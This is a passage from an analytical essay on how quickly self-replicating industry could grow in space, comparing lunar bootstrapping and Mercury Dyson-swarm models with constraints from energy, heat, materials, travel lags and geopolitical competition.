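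Frequent iteration could matter more. A company that launches every few days finds faults sooner than one that launches every few months and can try new designs at less risk. PitchBook estimates that SpaceX has reused Falcon boosters on 529 of 630 possible occasions, which gives it experience that a newcomer would lack. Copying may also be harder in space, because a rival can buy a robot on Earth and take it apart but cannot easily do the same with a machine on an asteroid.

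The largest advantage probably comes from building with material already in space. If a country launches 1,000 tonnes of machines that use this material to double their mass every year, it will have 32,000 tonnes in space after five years. A rival starting then could match it with 320 Starship-sized flights, which would cost $3.2 billion at $100 a kilogram, plus the cost of the machines. After ten years the first country would have a million tonnes, and the rival would need more than 10,000 flights. At three flights a day, those would take over nine years, while the first country's industry kept doubling.

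A rival with its own rockets could therefore recover from a delay of a few years, but perhaps not from one of a decade. Growth in space also makes launch capacity less important over time. A country with few rockets could still build a large industry if it sent a small set of self-copying machines early enough.

Stone and colleagues reach a similar view. In the summary in Forethought's newsletter, they estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close. They give a 10% chance that space merely reflects the balance of power on Earth and a 5% chance that the first mover gains complete dominance. Complete dominance depends on destroying rivals' rockets as they launch, a capability that Parrack expects the United States to build but refrain from using. These estimates therefore give little support to the idea that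 one country could peacefully take nearly everything just by arriving first.

### Could space make up for China's growth on Earth?

Parrack and Davidson also discussed whether a lead in space could make up for the United States falling behind China on Earth during an industrial explosion. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so this scenario is worth considering.

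The difficulty is timing. Suppose American industry in space starts at a ten-thousandth of the size of Chinese industry on Earth, and both double every year. The ratio stays the same until growth on Earth reaches its energy limit, after about nine doublings. American industry in space then needs another 13 doublings to catch up, for a total of 22 years. If it doubled every six months, it would catch up in about 11 years. But without air, water or outside suppliers, industry in space might well grow more slowly than industry on Earth, at least at first. China could also use its growing industry to build rockets. A country with 1% of launch capacity needs fewer than seven doublings to match the 99% that its rival has now.

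Readers of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argued about the same problem. One agreed that a one-year delay would be decisive, and therefore expected every country with self-copying industry to start growing immediately. Jordan Stone, who wrote the post, replied that a country far behind on Earth could still overtake the leader by putting its effort into space. It might already have mines and factories in space, or be willing to invest far more than others thought sensible. Another reader doubted that anyone could do this secretly, since developing the machinery would take a research programme larger than Apollo. Stone's reply is more convincing for the United States than for most countries, because it already has the rockets.

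Computing, which Shulman suggests moving off Earth first, may offer a quicker way to benefit from a lead in space. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Parrack and Moorhouse judge that orbital data centres are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030, but that solar power in orbit could eventually be cheaper than any energy source on Earth if Starship makes launches cheap enough. In that case the United States could use its advantage in rockets to run more AI workers long before it had factories on the Moon, although those workers would still need robots and materials on Earth.

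A lead in space could also affect politics before it affects output. Parrack and Davidson considered how it might shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. If China expected to dominate industry on Earth and the United States expected to control access to space, each would have something to offer the other, and both might prefer to agree on a division rather than risk being wrong.

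## Models of industry that grows in space from a small seed

Two published models start with a seed in space, the first package of machines from which an industry would grow, instead of carrying over a growth rate from Earth. One seed is about eight tonnes of equipment on the Moon. The other is a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, and that model ends with a Dyson swarm.

### Eight tonnes of machines on the Moon

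*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a lunar industry that makes more and more of its own equipment until it needs nothing from Earth. The team, all at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, first published the model in 2013.

The first landing carries five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together they weigh 7.7 tonnes and draw 64 kilowatts. The excavators dig up lunar soil, the refinery extracts metal from it, the printers turn the metal into parts, and the robots assemble the parts into new machines.

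Together, the eight printers make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. Near the lunar poles, where solar panels could work about 70% of the time, they would make 24.5 tonnes a year, so the seed would produce its own weight in just under four months. But its refinery makes only impure alloys, and machines built from them must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job. The seed would therefore take a little over nine months to build machines that can do everything it does.

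A 1980 NASA study called for a much larger seed of 100 tonnes, and a fifth of each new factory's mass would still have been imported. Metzger and colleagues can start with a smaller seed because their first machines don't have to copy themselves. Instead, those machines make cruder ones, which then make better ones. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working up to the present in a few decades, with the advantage that people on Earth already know how everything works.

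| Generation | What it can make | What Earth still sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Electronics |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, crude electronic components | Most electronics |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, 90% of its electronics | Chips |
| 4 | Advanced materials, chip-printing machines, 95% of its electronics | Chips |
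| 5 | Chips and robots, 99% of its electronics | The last 1% of electronics |
| 6 | Everything | Nothing |

The industry starts making chips late because the machines that make them are heavy and complicated. The third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment just to put up dust-free laboratories for chipmaking. But the industry can't import electronics forever. Electronics make up about 5% of the first landing's mass, and at that share an industry of 40,000 tonnes would contain 2,000 tonnes of them, about 50 times the total mass shipped from Earth in the model.

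Robots do all the physical work from the start, although people on Earth steer them at first, with a delay of about 2.5 seconds. By the sixth generation, the robots need almost no supervision. Metzger and colleagues expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2050. AI already reasons much better than that schedule implied, but robots' hands, which the model depends on heavily, have improved more slowly.

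### Two scenarios and their doubling times

The model has two main scenarios. If the printers run as fast as they can, a total of 41 tonnes landed on the Moon from Earth grows into an industry with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. If the printers average half that speed, only 12 tonnes are landed, and the industry grows to just 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) gives almost the same numbers for the small scenario, but in the large one 42 tonnes become 100,000 tonnes, which Metzger calls a better than 20,000-fold gain. That is actually a gain of about 2,400-fold, and 100,000 was the number of robots in the original paper, so the earlier figure of 40,000 tonnes looks more reliable.

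Growing from 7.7 tonnes to 40,000 takes a little over 12 doublings. Metzger and colleagues give about 20 years for the whole process, which implies a doubling time of 19 months. But they also space the generations two years apart, so the six steps in the table would take only 12 years, with a doubling every 12 months. In the small scenario, the equipment doubles only about four times, roughly once every three to five years.

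Metzger's later paper gives a timeline of two to four decades. Over 40 years, even the large scenario would have a doubling time of more than three years. The model is therefore consistent with doubling times from one year to several, depending on how hard the machines run and how long each generation lasts. The shortest are similar to the estimates for Earth, which is surprising because an industry in space has to make its own air and plastics.

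### Printers, sunlight and breakdowns

The speed of the printers limits how fast the industry can grow. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, a generation could take up to ten years to make the next.

More printers would help, but only up to a point, because the industry would have to copy them too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70% of the time, needs about six months to print its own weight. (The paper says three months, which fits its smaller, 169-kilogram printer.) If the new printer has to be 2.5 times as heavy, copying it takes 15 months. The paper favours printing moulds and casting the parts in aluminium or iron, which it suggests could easily raise the rate to a kilogram an hour.

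Small changes in output have large effects because they compound over the generations. Away from the poles, the panels would work only 40% of the time, and the final industry would be less than a tenth as large. If the robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the project would need 83 tonnes landed from Earth instead of 41, or another six to eight years.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) recalculates the output of what appears to be the same first set of machines under more cautious assumptions. If the printers make 0.1 kilograms an hour, the panels work 40% of the time and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, the seed makes 2.2 tonnes a year instead of 24.5. It then needs more than eight years to produce the heavier second generation. Each assumption is reasonable by itself, but together they would make the industry about 11 times slower at the start.

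The power supply may also be too small. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a self-copying lunar factory that weighs 20 tonnes and needs 2 megawatts, or 100 kilowatts per tonne. Metzger and colleagues allow about 8 kilowatts per tonne. The comparison is loose because the two designs do different things, but a twelvefold gap suggests that the seed's 64 kilowatts might not be enough. Extra panels would add mass to the first landing. Later generations have more margin because Metzger and colleagues deliberately set solar cell production far above what the industry needs.

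Metzger calls the modelling "simplistic" and says its purpose was to justify a larger study, which nobody had funded by 2016. The main worry is breakdowns. A robot can't easily work out why another robot has failed, and a replacement from Earth might fail for the same reason. Metzger would therefore build the industry next to a lunar base where astronauts could make repairs. At the International Space Station's cost per tonne, the equipment would cost $17 billion to $60 billion, and the base might cost another $88 billion. Better AI could do much of the astronauts' diagnostic work, but a person or robot would still have to replace the broken part.

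### From the Moon to the asteroids

The Moon's polar ice would eventually run short, so the fifth generation builds six spacecraft to carry 72 tonnes of machines and robots to the asteroid belt. From then on, Metzger and colleagues assume the industry triples every year, or doubles every 7.6 months.

The industry starts this stage using 10^15 joules a year, an average of about 32 megawatts. Its energy use triples each year and passes that of the United States, 10^20 joules a year, within 11 years. After 12 more years it uses a million times as much as the United States. The paper allows another decade to reach a billion times as much, although at that rate it would take only six or seven years.

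Tripling each year is the fastest growth the lunar model could justify. It assumes that each set of machines makes two more sets a year, but the lunar model's estimate is "two or fewer". If each set made only one, the industry would need 17 years instead of 11 to overtake the United States. The calculation also leaves out travel between asteroids. The million-fold and billion-fold figures come almost entirely from the assumed tripling, unlike the timeline on the Moon, which is based on masses and printing speeds.

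### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wrote *Eternity in six hours* to explore why nobody has seen signs of aliens. They wanted to show that a civilisation not far ahead of ours could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. Launching the probes would take an enormous amount of energy, so Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how to collect it with a Dyson swarm.

They would make the swarm out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors could be much thinner.

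The process is a loop in which collectors supply energy, the energy lifts and processes rock, and the rock becomes more collectors. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Ignoring Mercury's long nights, the first year works out as follows:

1. The panels receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and deliver a third of it, 3 gigawatts, as useful power.
2. A tenth of that power, 300 megawatts, runs electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. The rest goes into breaking down and processing rock, or is lost.
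3. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the launchers lift 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year.
4. Half of that material is suitable for collectors, which is enough for about 130 square kilometres.
5. Five years later, the new collectors are in orbit and begin to beam power back to Mercury.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this loop would take the whole planet apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The final batch of material would need another five years of processing, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

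### A delay of five years

The swarm doubles about every eight months on average, since it takes about 55 doublings to grow from one square kilometre to a full sphere and the swarm is complete in 36 years. People who discuss the paper online often mistake the five years for a doubling time, but at that rate the growth would take 276 years.

It can double so fast because each square kilometre launches enough material each year to build 130 more. The five-year lag only determines how long the owners wait for that return. The lag formula from Binder's work, g = k·e^(−gL), gives nearly the same doubling time, eight and a half months, with k at 134, L at five years and g therefore at 0.98.

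The formula also shows which assumption matters most:

| Time from launching material to a working collector | Doubling time with the paper's figures | Doubling time if each collector launches a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 23 months |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 4.3 months |

If the combined efficiency were a tenth of what the model assumes, growth would slow by less than half. Cutting the delay from five years to one would more than triple the growth rate. Armstrong and Sandberg are therefore right that most of the details inside the loop hardly matter to a result measured in decades.

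Their more important omission is the time and material needed to build mines, refineries and launchers. They count the energy for mining and refining but assume that all this equipment is available whenever there is power to run it. In the last four years, the launchers would have to lift more than two trillion tonnes a second.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm whose growth is limited by a shortage of launchers. A single launcher on Mars sends up one satellite every five seconds, so the swarm grows by the same amount every year, even though it soon supplies far more power than the launcher can use. If one launcher is added each year and 30% of the swarm's power goes back into construction, rapid growth begins only after 115 years. At 10%, it doesn't begin within 125 years. The Mercury swarm could double every eight months only if the number of launchers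 doubled just as fast.

### Could machines survive on Mercury?

Another problem is heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that towards the end, a large share of the Sun's output would go to one small planet. If all of that power reached the planet and turned into heat, the surface would reach 97,000 kelvins. Rock melts at about 2,000 kelvins and boils at about 3,000, and the most heat-resistant solid known melts at around 4,000.

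As on Earth, the heat can leave only as radiation, so the highest temperature the machines can stand limits how much power they can use. The second column below uses the essay's assumption that half the power lifts material and half becomes heat. The third uses Armstrong and Sandberg's own figure of a tenth for lifting, plus the assumption that the rest becomes heat on the surface.

| Highest surface temperature | Time to lift the whole planet, half the power becoming heat | Nine-tenths becoming heat |
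|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 480 years |

Moving the refining into orbit would bring the times closer to those in the second column, but machines that work on a surface hot enough to melt rock are hard to imagine. The essay describes several ways around this limit, such as tungsten barges floating on lava, but presents most of them as unlikely to work. The 31-year figure for the whole planet therefore isn't credible.

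Heat is a strong objection to dismantling Mercury, but a much weaker one to building a smaller, though still very large, swarm. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that collecting 1% of the Sun's power would take only 0.7% of Mercury's mass, with foil half a millimetre thick. At 2,000 kelvins, and with half the power becoming heat, lifting that mass would take about ten years. One per cent of the Sun's output is nearly 200 billion times the power humanity uses now.

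Thinner collectors would help in the same way. Replying to a critic online, one of the paper's two authors said he had come to prefer light foils, which would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it. Using asteroids would also spread the work over many places, each of which can shed its own heat. His biggest worry had become how to decide how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment, rather than energy or heat. Binder's planner solves this problem for 71 American industries, but nobody seems to have solved it for an industry in space.

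The critic had instead objected that mirrors can't focus sunlight to make anything hotter than the Sun's surface. This is true, and would limit the power reaching Mercury to about 5 × 10^21 watts, hundreds of times less than the paper's model uses near the end. But the author said the plan was to use collectors that turn sunlight into electricity and beam it down as microwaves, and the limit doesn't apply to those. In any case, the machines would melt long before the power reached that limit.

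### Stone's version with asteroids

Jordan Stone, whose post on competition in space was discussed in the previous section, rebuilt the Mercury model to test the effects of mining asteroids instead, placing the swarm much closer to the Sun, accounting for refining and varying the time needed to make each collector. He concluded that a full swarm would take "definitely longer than 20 years but not as long as 60".

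When a reader asked where this confidence came from, Stone admitted that the range "comes out of nowhere" in the post. He hadn't published the model, partly because it was unfinished and partly because he wasn't sure it was safe to show that Dyson swarms might be easier to build than people think. He asked readers to treat the range as the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a fair amount of time on the question, which is about the weight it deserves. If he started from a square kilometre of panels, 20 to 60 years would mean a doubling every four to 13 months.

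The asteroid belt contains less material than Stone's post implies. It weighs about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's mass. If half of that were made into a full sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the sphere would have 28 grams of material per square metre, about 140 times less than in the original design. That is enough for a metal film a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, but not for heavy solar panels. Moving the swarm closer to the Sun would shrink the sphere and allow thicker collectors, as long as they could withstand the heat.

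The same reader thought 20 years could be far too long. An industry that began on Mercury with a million tonnes (10^9 kilograms) of equipment would have to grow by a factor of 10^14 to reach roughly the mass of the planet. That takes about 46.5 doublings, or about four years at one doubling a month. The reader noted that this estimate ignores heat, and suggested that mining many cold asteroids might avoid the problem.

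The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | From a million tonnes to 10^23 kilograms |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years |
| 8 months | 31 years |
| 1 year | 47 years |
| 20 months | 78 years |

A million tonnes is also a very large starting mass. It is 25 times what the lunar industry has at the end of its large scenario, and about 17 doublings above the mass of its first landing.

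Stone agreed that five years to make a collector was "extremely conservative" and guessed that days or weeks might be enough. With a two-week delay and the paper's other figures, the lag formula gives a doubling about every week, and the swarm would be finished in little more than a year. That is hard to reconcile with his own minimum of 20 years, unless refining and infrastructure slow his model greatly. He suspected the real limit might be a scarce material, such as something in the onboard computers or argon for the engines.

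### How much a head start is worth

Stone also used his model to estimate what a late starter would have to spend to catch up. The first builder's collectors cover about 80 times their original area four years after the loop begins, and about 150 times after five years. A rival who started four years after a $500 million project would therefore have to spend $40 billion to match it. Both multiples fit a doubling time of about eight months. They don't apply to the first years of Armstrong and Sandberg's loop, because its first new collectors don't start work until the sixth year. In that loop, a rival who reacted within five years would be behind in material on its way to orbit but not yet in power.

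Stone adds that near the end of construction, after about 36 years, the first builder could have about five times as much energy as the second. At eight months per doubling, that is a lead of about a year and a half. The ratio would shrink again once the first swarm was complete and the second kept growing, unless the first builder used its advantage to stop the second or had already taken the material.

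His figure for the energy output of a small swarm is too low. He writes that 0.1% of a full swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, but it would intercept 4 × 10^23 watts, which is 20 billion times humanity's present energy use. His figure would be right only if the collectors turned about 3.5% of the sunlight into useful power. He is correct that 0.1% of a swarm is more than 80% of the way to a full one, since only ten of the 55 doublings remain.

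### What limits growth in each model

In the lunar model, growth depends on how quickly machines can make parts, and later on whether the industry can make its own chips. Energy is less of a constraint because the industry makes more solar cells than it needs. In the Mercury model, growth depends on how long material takes to become a working collector, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the machinery will keep up. Energy is again less of a constraint, since the collectors could power a much faster expansion than the five-year delay allows.

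Until the industry leaves the Moon, Metzger and colleagues calculate its doubling time from masses and printing speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate theirs from the delay and the efficiencies. But printing speed and the delay are guesses about machines that nobody has built, and each has a large effect on the result. The lunar model is the more useful guide to how fast industry in space could grow, because it includes the equipment that makes the equipment.

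A rough way to combine the two is to assume that the machinery on Mercury multiplies no faster than the lunar machines at their best, with each set making two more a year. If new sets take a year to start work, the lag formula gives a doubling time of about ten months, and 55 doublings take 45 years. If they take five years, as the collectors do, the doubling time is two years and the swarm takes about 110 years, not counting the slowdown from heat.

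## How energy, materials, transport and coordination change the result in space

The lunar and Mercury models derive growth rates from machines designed for space. Forecasters more often take a rate calculated for factories on Earth and apply it to space unchanged. Binder's rate of 0.79 a year, which includes robots and computing but no construction lags, is a good test of this approach. Rounded to 0.8, it doubles an economy in about ten months. Some of the conditions behind that rate improve in space, where sunlight is stronger in many places and nearly continuous in orbit. Others get worse, because some elements are scarce, shipments can take years and nobody is on site to make repairs.

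### Sunlight, darkness and waste heat

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. In the middle of the asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far out as Earth, it is about a seventh as strong as near Earth. The areas below assume panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity.

| Location | Average sunlight (watts per square metre of panel) | Panel area for an average of 1 megawatt |
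|---|---|---|
| Sunny place on Earth | 200 | 20,000 m² |
| Earth orbit with almost no darkness | 1,360 | 2,900 m² |
| Moon, away from the poles | 680 | 5,900 m² |
| Near the lunar poles, sunlit 70% of the time | 950 | 4,200 m² |
| Asteroid belt | 190 | 21,000 m² |
| Mercury's distance from the Sun | 9,100 | 440 m² |

The asteroid belt is about as good a place for solar panels as a desert on Earth, because although its sunlight is dimmer, clouds and night never interrupt it. Dim sunlight is therefore a weaker objection to asteroid industry than it seems.

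Working satellites need more panel area than the table shows. Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* that a megawatt of computing in a sunny orbit needs 5,640 square metres, nearly twice the table's figure. The panels also have to power the rest of the spacecraft and recharge its batteries after each pass through Earth's shadow, and they produce less power as they age.

On most of the Moon, the bigger problem is the two-week night. Keeping one kilowatt running through it would take about 1.8 tonnes of batteries storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A reactor would be much lighter. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* describes an earlier NASA concept that would deliver 40 kilowatts for ten years and weigh less than six tonnes, or under 150 kilograms per kilowatt. NASA has since asked for at least 100 kilowatts, and under a January 2026 agreement, it and the Department of Energy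 aim to develop a lunar reactor by 2030. An industry drawing 20 megawatts would need 200 reactors of 100 kilowatts each.

Factories could also stop work at night, but running half the time would halve their output, cutting the growth rate from 0.8 to 0.4 and lengthening the doubling time from ten months to 21. This is a strong reason to start near the poles.

A factory in space, like Earth itself, can shed its heat only as radiation. A surface at temperature T, in kelvins, radiates at most

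P = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

watts per square metre. At 300 K, a warm room temperature, that comes to about 460 watts from each side of a panel. Real radiators shed less. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a one-sided radiator at 20 to 30°C that gets rid of 370.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a worked example of the radiators needed to cool a satellite with one megawatt of computing. The satellite needs 1.25 megawatts of power in total. Radiators at 350 K shed about 500 watts per square metre, after subtracting the heat they absorb from their surroundings. The satellite therefore needs 2,500 square metres of them, which weigh 12.5 tonnes.

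Such estimates can be off by a factor of two or three. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses the same law to calculate that a 40-kilowatt Starlink satellite should have 38 square metres of radiating surface. Images suggest that the real radiators are two to three times smaller, perhaps because the satellite produces less power than assumed.

Hot processes are much easier to cool. A surface at 1,000 K radiates more than 120 times as much heat as one at 300 K, so a smelter can use a small radiator. Computers, chip plants and robots' motors have to stay cool, so they need large ones.

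Energy probably wouldn't prevent a doubling every year near Earth's distance from the Sun. Turyshev's panels, batteries and radiators together weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. A kilowatt supplies 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, so the power system could generate the energy used to make it within a year, even if that took 300 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, 20 times what aluminium smelting takes. But the power system also has to supply the energy to copy everything else. In Metzger and colleagues' model, the equipment in the first lunar landing weighs about 120 kilograms for each kilowatt it uses. If the whole industry doubles its mass in a year, that leaves 73 kilowatt-hours to make each kilogram of machinery. That is plenty for castings and frames, but very pure silicon and finished chips can take far more.

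### What the Moon and the asteroids lack

*Design and Development of a Modular Bucket Drum Excavator for Lunar ISRU* (2025) lists oxygen, silicon, iron and titanium in lunar soil, and water ice in some places. The soil is also rich in aluminium. Digging it up takes far less energy than extracting oxygen or water from it. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* cites excavators that use less than one watt-hour per kilogram of soil. Extracting a kilogram of oxygen takes 24 kilowatt-hours if the soil is one-tenth ilmenite, an ore of iron and titanium. Extracting a kilogram of water takes about three kilowatt-hours where the ground is 5% ice and ten where it is 1%, excluding digging and storage.

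Builders can skip most of that processing for simple structures. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026) describes using microwaves or a binder to turn barely processed soil into building parts, which avoids hauling bulk material from Earth. The quality is still uneven. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* reports a test in which ten samples of laser-melted imitation moon soil had an average strength of 94 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 56. Such material may be good enough for paving, but a bearing or a pressure tank needs metal of known composition. Extracting oxygen from soil leaves behind a mixture of metals that may need further refining.

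Carbon and nitrogen are scarce on the Moon. Each makes up roughly 100 parts per million of the soil, so a factory would have to process about 10,000 tonnes of soil to get a tonne of carbon for plastics, lubricants and steel. Metzger would get both elements from polar ice instead. Asteroids could supply more material. Carbon-rich ones typically contain a few per cent carbon, along with water, and metallic ones are mostly iron and nickel.

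Lunar soil contains only about ten parts per million of copper. On Earth, extraction becomes vastly harder once the concentration falls below about a hundred times that level. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, as on Earth, and its lower weight is an advantage for anything that has to fly. Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that aluminium, iron, silicon, magnesium and titanium have no such threshold, because they are common in ordinary rock. Those five elements could make up most of a space industry's mass.

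In space, a shortage of manufactured parts is a worse problem than a shortage of chemical elements. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) expects early industry beyond Earth to import precision components, specialised tools and spares, and identifies robot autonomy, robust manufacturing and precision supply chains as the main limits. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a plant that makes water and oxygen would still need pumps, membranes and catalysts from Earth, and a locally built power station would at first need imported solar cells, converters and electronics.

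The same paper models a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year. Over ten years, including three to reach full output, it cuts the mass Earth must supply from 1,000 tonnes to 419. The 419 tonnes include the plant itself, but even at full output it still needs 15 tonnes a year of imported materials and support, plus replacements for its power supply.

Those imports are modest for a plant of fixed size, but they become a serious obstacle when the industry keeps doubling. If it starts with 2,400 tonnes, doubles every year and imports 1% of the mass of every new machine, the imports alone would fill three Starship flights a day, at 100 tonnes each, after 12 doublings. If the imported share were 5%, imports would reach that level in fewer than ten doublings. Launch capacity could grow too, especially during an industrial explosion on Earth, but from then on it would limit how fast industry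 in space could grow.

### Travel time as a construction lag

A machine in transit produces nothing, so travel time slows growth just as construction time does. In the lag formula, g = k·e^(−gL), g is the growth rate with delay, k is the growth rate without it, and L is the delay in years. With k at 0.8, a two-year delay on all capital lengthens the doubling time from ten months to 22, and a five-year delay lengthens it to nearly three years.

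A delay slows growth by a larger proportion when factories are more productive. With k at 2, the top of Binder's range in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a two-year delay lengthens the doubling time from four months to 14. Factories are two and a half times as productive as with k at 0.8, but with the delay the economy grows only 1.6 times as fast.

Two years is a realistic delay between finishing a machine on Earth and its arrival in the asteroid belt. The trip that uses the least fuel takes about 15 months. Good departure dates for a given asteroid also come about 15 months apart, so a machine finished at a random time waits nearly eight months on average. The Moon is only a few days away, so travel barely affects growth there.

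But an industry that builds most of its machines where it uses them doesn't have to ship everything. Let s be the share of new capital that travels and assume that everything else starts work at once. The growth rate then satisfies

g × [(1 − s) + s·e^(gL)] = k

The table gives doubling times in months.

| Delay | k = 0.8, all capital waits | k = 0.8, a tenth waits | k = 2, all capital waits | k = 2, a tenth waits |
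|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 14 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 years | 22 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 years | 35 | 19 | 24 | 13 |

At the lower growth rate, making nine-tenths of the capital locally removes three-quarters of the slowdown caused by a two-year delay. The remaining tenth still slows growth, because an industry growing at 0.64 a year has to order those parts two years ahead, when it is less than a third of the size it will be when they arrive.

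An asteroid industry could therefore do best by staying on one asteroid for a long time. At 120 kilograms per kilowatt, an industry that used as much power as the world does now would weigh 2.4 billion tonnes, less than an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across. The asteroid would have to contain nearly all the elements the industry needed, or the industry would face delays from trading with other asteroids.

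Distance also forces an industry to hold more spares. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers 20 machines that each fail about once in 30 years. To be 99% sure of not running out, the owners need eight spares if no help can arrive for five years, but only one if they can repair a machine locally within about five weeks.

### Factories with nobody on site

Parts of industry already run without people for weeks at a time. Metzger cites a Fanuc factory in Japan where robots built about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. They stopped only when the building ran out of space for finished robots. But people at other companies made the parts, and people repaired unusual breakdowns.

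Metzger also cites an estimate that at least 85% of the work in the industries space needs most, such as machinery and electronics, could be automated by 2016. On Earth, output could then grow nearly sevenfold before workers ran short, because people could move from other jobs into the remaining 15%. An asteroid has no such reserve of workers. People on Earth could steer robots on the Moon, but a signal to the asteroid belt and back takes half an hour to an hour.

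Supervision also has to become far more efficient as the industry grows. If one person supervises ten machines at the start and the staff never expands, each person has to supervise about ten million after 20 doublings. Partial automation could be enough for several doublings on Earth, but it would become inadequate early in a project of this length.

Ordinary breakdowns would be manageable. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that machines will keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail. If a tenth of them broke beyond repair each year, growth without delays would slow from 0.8 to 0.7. Faults that affect every machine at once are more dangerous, and self-copying machines are likely to have them because they share designs and software. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns that identical backups offer no independent protection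 against the same contamination or software defect. An industry could reduce the risk by keeping several designs in production, but it would then need more kinds of parts.

### Would the owners keep reinvesting?

All these doubling times assume that the industry uses all its output to expand. If the owners took half the output for other uses, k would drop from 0.8 to 0.4. With a two-year delay, the doubling time would rise from 22 months to 34, and 20 doublings would take 57 years instead of 37.

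Owners might want a return long before then. Computing is the most likely early export, but it isn't profitable yet. Turyshev estimates that orbital data centres could compete with those on Earth only if building and launching them costs at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs three to 14 times that.

Space industry would also compete with industry on Earth for money. If industry doubled every year on Earth and every 22 months in space, a seed launched today would grow about 30-fold in nine years. Industry on Earth would grow about 500-fold in the same period and could then launch a seed 500 times as large. Owners who cared only about the size of their space industry would therefore do better to wait, as long as Earth had room to grow and they could launch the bigger seed. They would have a reason to launch early if they needed the experience or feared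 that a rival would claim the best resources.

The objection that production must eventually serve someone's consumption is stronger in space, where an industry could go decades without selling anything. When readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* debated this objection, one replied that countries might build for an arms race or to remake the world according to an ideology. Another thought these scenarios were too specific to be the normal future of an economy.

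Binder thinks rivalry would defeat most attempts at restraint. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. He concludes that "someone would say yes," because any country that allowed the robots would be much richer within a few years, and that temptation would never go away. He also discussed this problem in his July interview with Forethought.

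This argument is strongest on Earth, where Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the rewards would come quickly. In space, few countries have large rockets, and launches are easy to see. A treaty against launching self-copying machines would therefore require monitoring far fewer places than a ban on robot factories. Countries could also enforce the treaty after a launch by withholding chips or bearings, as long as the industry still needed them from Earth. They would lose that leverage once the industry could make everything itself, so an agreement on space would have to come early, while the industry still looked small and harmless.

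Vasco Grilo commented on the Forethought interview that Binder's analyses show possibility but not likelihood. He is right about the growth rates, because an input-output table contains no information about what governments will allow. The argument from competition does bear on likelihood, but it relies on reasoning about incentives and gives no probability. Competition would also have to keep driving growth for much longer in space. On Earth, a few years of rivalry could be enough for several doublings, while 20 doublings at 22 months each would require governments and owners to keep choosing growth for about 37 years.

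### From 20 megawatts to 20 terawatts

To see the effect of all these assumptions, suppose an industry in space starts with 20 megawatts of power and grows to 20 terawatts, about as much as the world uses now. This is a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings. Twenty megawatts is roughly what *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates for a settlement of 1,000 people that makes its own replacement equipment.

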